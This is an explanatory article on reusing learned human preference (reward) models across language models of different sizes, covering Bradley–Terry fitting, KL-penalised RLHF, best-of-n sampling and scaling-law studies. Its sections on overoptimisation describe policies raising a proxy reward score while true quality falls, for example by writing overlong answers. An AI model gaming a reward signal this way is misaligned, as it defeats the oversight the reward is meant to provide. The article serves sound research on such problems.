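# Reusing learned human preference models across AI models of different sizes

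## What a learned preference model is and what it means to reuse one

A learned preference model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use preference models to teach them how to answer. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. Much of what users want, such as a clear explanation or a suitable tone, is very hard to express as a formula, but people can usually pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into a training signal.

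A learned preference signal takes money and time to build. Developers release models in several sizes and replace them often, so they want to know whether a signal learned for a model of one size still works for a larger or smaller one. That depends on which part of the signal they keep, and the parts come from different steps of the method.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer.

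A preference model is trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the judge preferred. The judge is often a paid labeller, but can also be a user or another language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes asking labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Each preference is only relative, and as Lambert points out, both answers may be correct or both wrong.

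A reward model gives each answer a single score. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs one number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used an early version of this method and built the reward model on the policy's network, because judging text requires some understanding of language. So a reward model has its own size and inherits many of the strengths and weaknesses of the language model it came from.

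To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The assumption is that

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a judge would choose A about 73 times in 100. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison, training pushes down the loss

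−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is about 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's.

Adding 10 to both scores gives A 11.2 and B 10.2. The difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Only differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful, so a score of 3 from one reward model is not better than a score of 1 from another. To compare two reward models, researchers have to fix a zero point by convention. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model so that the starting policy's answers averaged zero. Doubling the original scores to 2.4 and 0.4, however, keeps their order but raises the predicted probability to 0.88.

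In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pushed too far, this raises the score while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the policy as it stood before preference training. The policy π maximises

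average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over the training prompts x and over answers y that π itself produces. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the reference model π_ref, and it is zero when the two agree. The number β sets the price of moving.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling cancels any constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this cancellation to prove that such a constant changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

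In this solution, the tuned policy's behaviour depends on the reference model as well as the scores, so reusing the scores with a larger model can produce different behaviour. Suppose β is 1 and A and B are the only possible answers. If the reference model gives each of them a 50% probability, the tuned policy gives A 73%. If the reference model gives A only 10%, the same two scores raise A to just 23%.

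A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the top one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) presents this as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning and gives a formula for how far it moves from the original policy: log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. The formula does not include the size of the policy or the reward model.

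The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer the judge preferred. Random guessing gets 50%. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) formally define accuracy using only the sign of the score difference, so scores of 1.2 and 0.2 count the same as 100 and 0. They also warn that accuracy depends on which pairs the tester picks, so accuracy on a benchmark full of other models' answers may be a poor guide to accuracy on the answers that the policy in training will write.

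No one should expect a preference model to predict human choices with 100% accuracy, because people disagree with one another. The InstructGPT labellers agreed on about 73% of pairs. The project's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of a held-out group of labellers 69.6% of the time.

### Four things that can move between models

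The pipeline leaves behind four products that a developer might want to keep, and "reusing a preference model" can refer to any of them.

In the most direct kind of reuse, a developer uses an existing reward model's scores to train a new policy. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters using only 6-billion-parameter reward models. This is mathematically possible because a reward model can score a text regardless of which model wrote it. Razin and colleagues treat choosing a public reward model as an ordinary alternative to training one.

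A reward model can also create training data for a new model by labelling pairs of answers that nobody has compared. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains a weak reward model on trusted labels for one part of a dataset, uses it to label the other part, and trains a stronger model on those new labels. The labels are soft, so each gives the probability that the first answer is better, such as 0.73, instead of only recording which answer is better. Once trained, the stronger model compares answers on its own, and its preferences may differ from the weak model's.

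Preference tuning leaves a trace in the policy as well. For any answer y, a developer can compute

β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

which is positive where tuning made the answer more likely and negative where tuning made it less likely. Rafailov and colleagues showed that this log-ratio works as a reward in its own right (an implicit reward). The two-answer example bears this out. Whether the reference model started A at 50% or at 10%, the log-ratio of A minus the log-ratio of B comes to 1, which is the original score difference. So a developer can tune a small model, extract the log-ratio and apply it to a larger model that has had no preference tuning.

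A developer can also reuse the comparisons themselves, which are plain text, to fit a new reward model or tune a new policy. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained three language models from 2024 and 2025 partly on summary comparisons from 2020 and assistant comparisons from 2022. But older models or people wrote the answers in those sets, and the new policy's answers may be very different. Lambert calls comparisons on-policy when the answers come from the current family of models, and considers such data particularly important for effective training.

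Methods of reuse differ in how much of the old model they carry over. Reusing the old reward model's scores brings all of its errors into every step of the new training run. Human comparisons avoid this because they come directly from labellers, but the developer has to repeat the fitting. Labels and log-ratios fall somewhere between the two.

The direction of reuse also matters. In large-to-small reuse, the signal comes from the larger model, as when Banerjee and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter judge label comparisons for models of 7 and 8 billion. Small-to-large reuse is riskier because the smaller model may fail to detect what makes a better answer good. InstructGPT involved both, since its 6-billion-parameter reward models were larger than its smallest policy and far smaller than its largest.

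*PoEM* (2026) combined policies trained on five reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to imitate a policy trained on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. All six reward models had learned from the same comparisons. The combination recovered the whole gain in reward, and on 325 of 347 prompts it came closer to the target policy than a second training run on the 8-billion model did. But policies trained on nine reward models from other groups, some as large as 8 billion parameters, recovered only 60% of the gain when combined. The outside reward models with published benchmark scores were also weaker, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the different data.

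### Why developers want reuse

Human labels are expensive, although estimates of their price differ widely. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. Banerjee and colleagues use figures of $1.30 for a human comparison and one to two cents for a synthetic one, including the cost of generating the answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a series of open reward models, gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 for pairs that took annotators between ten seconds and five minutes each. Complete datasets cost far more, and Lambert gives a contract of about $500,000 as an example of a smaller one.

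Time may be the tighter limit. The Skywork annotation took roughly nine months with fewer than 20 annotators. Developers now release new base models every few months, so a model can be replaced before labelling that takes that long is finished.

Saving compute is a separate reason to prefer a small reward model. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every answer that the policy samples, and a larger model uses more compute for each score. Ouyang and colleagues chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters partly to save compute and partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

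Small-to-large reuse also matters for scalable oversight, the area of AI safety that looks for ways to supervise models whose work people cannot properly check. In that situation, the preference signal comes from someone less able than the model it trains. Researchers can study this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor, and they can measure what is lost because they hold trusted labels that the small model never saw. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* adds a further difficulty, which is that weak supervision may exist only for a narrow slice of behaviour, while a reward model in use has to judge behaviour outside that slice reliably.

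### What "larger" means

A model's "size" can mean its parameter count, its training compute, or its capability. Parameter count is the number of adjustable values in the network, so an "8B" model has about 8 billion. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, and it grows with the parameter count and the amount of training text. Capability is how well the model performs tasks, which only testing can establish.

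Within one model family, the three tend to rise together because the developer trains each size in a similar way. Experiments on scale mostly compare models from the same family, so an apparent effect of size may really be an effect of capability. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that larger reward models did better on *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one right answer out of four. They attributed this to stronger underlying language models.

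Size and performance are much less closely linked across model families. An 8B Skywork reward model topped the same benchmark with 84.1, ahead of every 70B-class model. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7B Qwen model beat ones built on 70B Llama models. Data explains part of this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 290,000 well-curated preference pairs were enough for an 8B reward model to pass the previous best open 70B one.

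Human preference for a model's answers does not measure its capability. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the original 175B GPT-3. The smaller model was better at doing what users asked, but it was not more capable in general. Experiments within one model family don't cover a case that developers often meet, in which a newer 8B model replaces an older 70B one and is more capable despite having fewer parameters.

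## What reward models of different sizes learn from the same comparisons

If a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters learned the same preferences as one with 8 billion from the same comparisons, a developer could use the small one and save most of the compute. The two agree about most ordinary answers, but they differ more on matters of fact and on bad answers that look good. Those differences start to matter when a developer optimises a policy hard against the scores.

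### Early results on scale

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), one of the first broad studies of model size, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They compared two ways of teaching the models what a good answer is. In imitation learning, the model is trained only on good answers and learns to reproduce them, while in preference modelling it learns to tell better answers from worse ones.

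Preference modelling did much better when answers could vary across many levels of quality, as summaries do, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. When an answer could only be right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests, the two methods performed similarly at every size.

Askell and colleagues tried an extra stage of training on public data that record preferences indirectly, such as the popularity of answers on Stack Exchange, or Wikipedia edits that other editors quickly reverted. After this stage, the large models learned noticeably more from a small set of comparisons (500 or 5,000 pairs). The researchers also expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the skill of the preference model that supplies the reward, but later results fit that expectation only loosely.

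All of this concerns how accurate each size is, which doesn't determine how often two sizes agree. Two reward models that each get 75% of pairs right can disagree on as many as half of all pairs if they get different pairs wrong.

### How far small and large reward models agree

The Skywork series allows a cleaner test, because its developers trained seven reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the same 26 million curated pairs. Four of them start from Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and three from Meta's Llama family. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives these scores for the four Qwen3 models:

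| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2, average | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 |
| RewardBench 2, several acceptable answers | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 90.3 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 54.8 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 70.1 |

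RM-Bench varies the style of the answers separately from their content. In its easy pairs the better answer also has the more attractive style, and in its hard pairs the worse answer does. Size makes almost no difference on easy pairs, but on hard pairs the smallest model scores barely above chance and the 8B model scores 15 points higher. Factuality scores rise by nearly 22 points across the four sizes, and mathematics scores by only about 5. Scores don't always rise with size, though. On JudgeBench, a collection of difficult pairs from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, the 4B model scored 69.5 and the 1.7B model 72.9.

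Benchmark scores don't show whether two reward models rank the same answers in the same order. *PoEM* measures this directly for six reward models from the Skywork series. The 8B model, built on Llama, scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and the five smaller ones score between 61 and 76. The researchers scored several answers to each prompt and subtracted the prompt's average from each score, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answers a model prefers. They then fitted a weighted sum of the five small models' scores to predict the large model's scores, and tested it on answers left out of the fit.

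The weighted sum explained 87% of the variation in the large model's scores (R² = 0.87). The best single small model explained 84% (a correlation of about 0.92), so adding the other four hardly helped. The nine reward models from other groups together explained 55%, and the best of them explained 43%. Shared training data may matter more here than similar size, though the outside models' weaker benchmark scores again make the comparison harder to interpret.

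A model can explain 84% of the variation in everyday scores and still trail by 8 points or more on a benchmark. Most of that variation probably comes from large, obvious differences, such as one answer addressing the question and another going off topic, while benchmarks are deliberately built from close and misleading cases. The answers in the *PoEM* test also came from a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters, whose failures are likely to be easy to see. A stronger policy writes answers that are harder to tell apart, so agreement on them could well be lower. The researchers tested only one large reward model, so 0.87 is a single measurement and may be too favorable.

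### Which preferences improve with size

*WorldPM* (2025), a larger study from the team behind the Qwen models, trained preference models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from public forums. The models got steadily better at spotting deceptive features in answers as model size and the amount of data increased. The ability to judge questions of objective knowledge with well-defined answers appeared only in the larger models. Performance on subjective preferences, gathered from a limited number of people or AI judges, showed no clear trend with either model size or the amount of data.

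The first two findings match the Skywork scores on hard pairs and factuality. The third matches less well, because the Qwen3-based Skywork models improved modestly on a benchmark of real users' preferences, from 65.3 at 0.6B to 70.6 at 8B. One plausible reason for weak scaling on matters of taste is that people often disagree about which answer is better, as the InstructGPT labellers did, and extra capacity doesn't let a model predict a choice on which people split.

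If this pattern holds, a small reward model can be a fair substitute for a large one when the comparisons are about tone or layout, but a much worse substitute when they depend on which answer is true. Pan's (2025) results for very small reward models, in *Tiny Reward Models*, are nearly the reverse of what *WorldPM* would suggest. Pan trained separate 400-million-parameter models for reasoning, safety and chat. On the first version of RewardBench, the reasoning model scored 91.2, against 90.6 for a 70B reward model. The safety model scored 89.3 against 92.8, and the chat model did worst, with 78.8 against 89.7.

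Pan acknowledges that the comparison is uneven. The small models are given both answers at once and pick one, while an ordinary reward model scores each answer alone. Each small model also specialized in one area, and a single 400-million-parameter model for all three areas scored only 75.6 overall. Pan suspects that the weak chat score came from a lack of conversational training, and one pass over conversational data raised it to 83.9. A reward model's weaknesses can therefore come from its base model's training data as much as from its size.

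### What the base model contributes

The Skywork results also show this at a fixed size. The two 8B models were trained on the same pairs, but the Llama-based model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 and the Qwen3-based model scored 78.2. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, they scored 86.5 and 70.1. Going from 4B to 8B within the Qwen3 family added less than 3 points on either test, so doubling the parameters changed the scores less than switching the base model did.

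Some of these differences concern values as well as skill. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama with ones built on Gemma, Google's family of open models. The researchers gave a reward model a prompt and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, to find the words it rated highest and lowest. They used tools from psycholinguistics to sort those words by the values they express. Reward models already in public use differed systematically in their values depending on their base model.

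The researchers traced the differences to the probabilities that the instruction-tuned models assign to words, and traced those in turn to the pretrained models. Because public reward models also differ in their training data, which could have produced the same pattern, the team trained its own reward models on Llama and Gemma, controlling for the source and quantity of the comparisons. The differences appeared again, probably because comparisons determine a reward model's scores only for answers like the ones labellers saw, while the base model's tendencies shape its scores for other answers. The study compared model families, and models of different sizes within a family may share more of these tendencies than Llama and Gemma do.

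Malik and colleagues found a related but smaller effect when they had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant and remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, went further and used no human preferences. They cut passages of mathematical web text in two. For each opening, they treated the true continuation as the preferred answer and the continuations of the other passages in the batch as rejected answers. A batch of 32 passages therefore yields 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons without any labelling. They trained the reward model on these comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss,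 plus a penalty that keeps scores close to zero.

After 11 million tokens of this, a small amount by current standards, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had risen by up to 7.7 points on average and by up to 16.1 on mathematics. Safety improved too, by 5.4 points in the best configuration, though the text was all about mathematics. The final averages depended heavily on the base model:

| Base model | RewardBench 2 |
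| --- | --- |
| Llama, 1B | 33.2 |
| Llama, 3B | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 57.0 |

Random guessing scores about 25 on most of this benchmark. At 3B parameters, the Qwen model scored 10 points higher than the Llama model, while tripling the Llama model's size added 3 points. Part of the gap between families exists because the Qwen models had already been instruction-tuned and the Llama models had not.

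Fan and colleagues used their 7B reward model to train a 3B policy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the policy's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. As a control, they repeated the run with the same network before any reward training, when its scoring layer was still random, and accuracy rose to 39.9%. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from the preferences that the reward model had learned. In the same experiment, the 3B Skywork reward model had lower benchmark scores than the 8B one but produced a better 3B policy (43.9% against 41.9%) and a better 8B policy. This fits poorly with the early expectation that policies would improve in proportion to the quality of their preference model.

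Without the penalty on large scores, the web-trained reward model picked better solutions to school mathematics problems in best-of-n sampling as n grew from one to a handful. Its choices then got worse as n increased further, and at large n they were worse than random selection.

### Overoptimisation and the size of the reward model

A reward model can agree with human judgement on typical answers and still be wrong about the few it scores highest, which are the ones optimisation selects. To find out how reward model size affects these errors, researchers have to measure true quality at many points during optimisation, and buying human labels for every point would cost too much.

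Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, and defined its scores as the truth. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the better one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised the same policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

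The gold score first rose and then fell. Its path depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, which the researchers measured as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score was

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β are fitted to each curve, and this β is unrelated to the penalty in the training objective for moving away from the starting model. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement from optimisation, and β is how quickly that rate falls.

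For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain d − 0.25d² reaches its maximum of 1 at d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), which takes about 147 samples per prompt according to the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. If the developer keeps increasing n until d = 4, the gain falls back to zero.

If a larger reward model halves β to 0.125, the peak moves to d = 4 and doubles in height to 2, since the peak gain is α²/4β. Few developers could reach this peak by sampling, because a KL divergence of 16 nats requires about 24 million answers per prompt. But even with the same 147 samples, the larger model raises the gain from 1 to 1.5.

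Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold α constant across all sizes, and only β changed. So a small proxy improves the policy about as quickly as a large one early in training, but its policy peaks sooner and lower. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from about 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from a KL divergence of about 7 nats to about 20.

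Gao and colleagues connect α and β to different kinds of error, which could explain why β depends on size and α doesn't. Suppose first that the proxy's score is the true score plus independent random noise. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to raise the score, so the true gain is smaller than the proxy's score suggests. This lowers α, but under their assumptions about the noise, the true score never falls as the proxy score rises, so this kind of noise cannot bend the curve downwards.

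Something else must cause the fall, and the researchers attribute most of it to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If the longer answer was always better in the comparisons, a proxy may learn that more length is always better, and a policy trained on its scores will write answers far longer than is useful. On this reading, a larger reward model has a smaller β because its scores stay more accurate on unfamiliar answers. This explanation is reasonable, but the curves alone cannot prove it.

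One example in the paper uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge". Among 100, the top answer was a muddled one about a tornado, which the proxy scored almost four times as high as the sponge and the gold model scored well below zero. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages. The gold model is also a reward model, and its rating of the pothole shows that its scores can be odd too.

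The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. They also varied the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and the larger ones needed nearly as many comparisons to pass this threshold. Above it, all sizes improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to overoptimisation, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. If that is right, parameter count matters mainly because it makes a reward model more accurate.

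Every model in the study, including the gold model, came from the GPT-3 family, so the proxies may have shared some of the gold model's errors and looked safer than they would against human judges. Using a gold model also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. The proxies covered a thousandfold range of sizes, but the researchers tried only two policy sizes, and that more limited experiment bears on a different kind of reuse.

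### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and let K be the largest KL divergence that the developer allows. The best achievable gain in true reward then grows roughly as

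√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. While K is smaller, the gain grows as √K, which agrees with the early part of the best-of-n curve in the 2022 study, where R is close to α√K. Once K passes log M, further optimisation has no more information to use and risks overoptimisation. Adding comparisons raises the maximum gain slowly, because the maximum grows as √(log M). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the maximum gain by only about 41%.

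The proof assumes a simplified setting with a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. The starting policy picks answers independently of their rewards, so their expected reward is the mean of the distribution.

One half of the argument is a limit on how much reward a policy can gain by moving away from its starting point. A policy that picks answers without information gets the mean reward, and it can get more only by shifting probability towards answers with high rewards. Rewards far above the mean are rare under a normal distribution, so each further increase requires more divergence than the last. By a standard inequality, a policy with divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. At K = 4, this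 is about 2.8 standard deviations.

The number of answers compared sets a second ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data carry no information about any others. Only about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, and the policy can do no better than find the best of them. The expected maximum of N normal draws grows only as √(2 log N), so this ceiling is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two ceilings applies.

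Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can achieve a gain of the same order as these upper limits. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses up the M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. The policy draws a few relevant answers from this set and keeps the highest-ranked one. The argument still works with noisy labels because each answer takes part in many comparisons, so the errors average out.

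The experiments used a 70B gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, the researchers found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts, and tested which function of M best described those peaks. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation for the 0.6B proxy, 98.9% for the 1.7B and 97.2% for the 4B. Replacing best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning gave almost the same figures.

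The evidence clearly rules out growth that is linear in M or √M, which explained only 57% and 80% of the variation for the 0.6B proxy. The evidence is much weaker for choosing between √log M and log M. Log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy and fit marginally better than √log M when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, √log M fit better for the two larger proxies by a statistically significant margin. Each fit uses only ten trained models and has two free constants, so small differences between fits are weak evidence.

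The theory's assumptions also differ from practice. In all four prompts the researchers examined, gold scores for real answers were not normally distributed and had a longer tail on the low side. The experiments used no human judges and trained no policy. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so they don't show what happens when a developer collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

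A more basic problem is that the law does not include model size. In the simplified world, the comparisons are the only source of information about which answers are good. A real reward model starts from a language model that already encodes much of this information, and it scores new answers by their resemblance to old ones. The proof accounts for this generalisation only through the single number p. Good fits at three sizes indicate that the gain grows with data in a similar way for each, but a larger proxy could still gain more from the same comparisons, as it did in the 2022 experiments.

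## One reward model used to train policies of different sizes

A developer who releases a model in several sizes may use one finished reward model to train several policies. This works over a very wide range of policy sizes, but larger policies usually gain fewer points. This seems to be mostly because they have less left to improve, though flaws in the reward model probably contribute in some cases.

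### How developers pair reward models with policies

Ouyang and colleagues used 6B reward models to train policies up to about 29 times as large. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), needs a value function, a network that estimates how much reward an answer will earn while the policy is still writing it. The team started the value function from a copy of the reward model, and 175B reward models made a poor starting point because their training was unstable. A 175B reward model could in principle predict the comparisons better, but in preliminary runs the 6B ones led to equally strong policies. Sharing one reward model also made it easier to isolate the effect of policy size.

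Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at every size, and at 175B they did so 85% of the time. InstructGPT had also been trained earlier on answers written by people, so these results overstate the reward model's contribution. They are still direct evidence from human judgements that training against a much smaller reward model can be part of a successful method.

Small reward models remained normal for some time. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the reward model as usually much smaller than the language model. Recent NVIDIA reports on open models describe reward models that are larger than the policies they train. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters with one 72B reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) turns a 235B Qwen model into a generative reward model for a much smaller policy. A generative reward model writes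 its verdict as text, often after some reasoning, whereas an ordinary one outputs only a number. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows the Nano recipe for another policy, with a generative reward model built on the same 235B model.

NVIDIA's researchers chose large reward models mainly for robustness. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments, which compared reward models from 7B to 72B, the smaller ones scored answers more on style than on overall quality. The larger ones were more reliable on answers unlike those in their training data. Even with the 72B model, prompts from outside its training data often made the policy's training unstable or caused it to collapse. The team therefore took its prompts from the comparisons used to train the reward model. It also removed math prompts, because including them had lowered the policy's score on a competition benchmark by 2%.

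All three reports come from one company and concern policies much smaller than their judges. A developer training its largest model has no larger judge of its own to use, so its position is closer to that of the InstructGPT team.

### Larger policies gain less

Gao and colleagues ran a small experiment on policy size alongside their main one. They optimised two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against a proxy reward model with only 12 million parameters. The 6B policy did better overall, but its gold score rose less from start to peak. They found similar results when they repeated the experiment with a 3B proxy.

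The larger policy did not overoptimise sooner, although it might be expected to find answers that the proxy overrates more quickly. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for the two policies. The 6B policy moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps. The researchers suggest that training mostly reweights answers the starting policy could already give. On this view, a larger policy starts with a better model of how people write good answers but puts no extra pressure on the reward model. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

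Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested a wider range of policy sizes, using models from the Chinese GLM family. They trained their reward models on comparisons and on right-or-wrong labels for mathematics and code. They measured the average gain across MATH, GPQA (hard science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). With a 32B reward model, the gain fell from 4.4 percentage points to 1.9 as the policy grew from 9B to 200B parameters. The gain also shrank with policy size under a 200B reward model.

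The newest measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which used 4B generative reward models to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in creative writing. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the reward model picked one, and direct preference optimization made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. A 32B gold model, trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, evaluated the results. The researchers compared "answer-only" reward models, which output just a verdict, with "thinking" reward models, which reason first. The two kinds were also trained differently, so the difference in their results may not be due to reasoning.

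With the answer-only judge, larger policies ended up better throughout the range. The 4B policy peaked at an Elo rating of 1488 and the 8B policy at 1736. A 400-point Elo lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred, so the gold model should prefer the 8B policy's story about 81% of the time. These ratings measure how good each policy became, not how much it improved, so they are compatible with the shrinking gains in the older studies.

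The thinking judge produced a different pattern. The 8B policy again reached the highest peak, but it did so around step 130 of about 460 and then got worse. The 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end. Between steps 320 and 460, the thinking judge's own rating of the 4B policy rose from 1808 to 1972 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The researchers fitted these ratings separately, so they aren't comparable with the ones above.)

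The early peak of the 8B policy is hard to reconcile with the 2022 result. Part of the conflict could come from how the peaks were measured, because Gao and colleagues located them by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training step. But the larger policy in the 2022 experiment moved more slowly per step, so counting steps should have put its peak later. The judges and training methods also differ, and the 2026 study has only one run for each combination of policy and judge. Its result is best read as a warning that a larger policy can need a much earlier stopping point, at least with some judges.

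### Why the gain shrinks

The simplest explanation is that a larger policy has less room to improve. If so, the gain should shrink even under a perfect reward model, roughly in line with the policy's distance from the top score. Another possibility is that the reward model's scores separate good answers from bad ones, but the differences between its scores for good answers are mostly noise. In that case, a more accurate reward model should restore much of the lost gain. The reward model could also make systematic errors, such as rewarding length for its own sake, and a larger policy might reach the overrated answers sooner. The result should then be an earlier peak and a wider gap between proxy and gold scores.

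#### Room to improve

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7 and 32 billion parameters against the same seven reward models and averaged the scores over 20 benchmarks. They designed the experiment for another purpose, but the results also show how much each reward model improved policies of different sizes. The 7B policy started at 54.95 and the 32B policy at 64.49. The table gives each gain in points and as a share of the distance from the starting score to 100.

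| Reward model | Gain, 7B policy | Gain, 32B policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2, 7B | 0.00 (0%) | −0.20 (−0.6%) |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1.20 (2.7%) | 0.76 (2.1%) |
| Skywork, 8B | 2.09 (4.6%) | 1.59 (4.5%) |
| Skywork, 27B | 2.89 (6.4%) | 2.15 (6.1%) |
| WorldPM, 72B | 3.88 (8.6%) | 2.66 (7.5%) |
| POLAR, 1.8B | 5.40 (12.0%) | 4.06 (11.4%) |
| POLAR, 7B | 5.95 (13.2%) | 5.98 (16.8%) |

The 32B policy gained fewer points with six of the seven reward models, but most of that difference disappears when the gains are measured as a share of the remaining distance.

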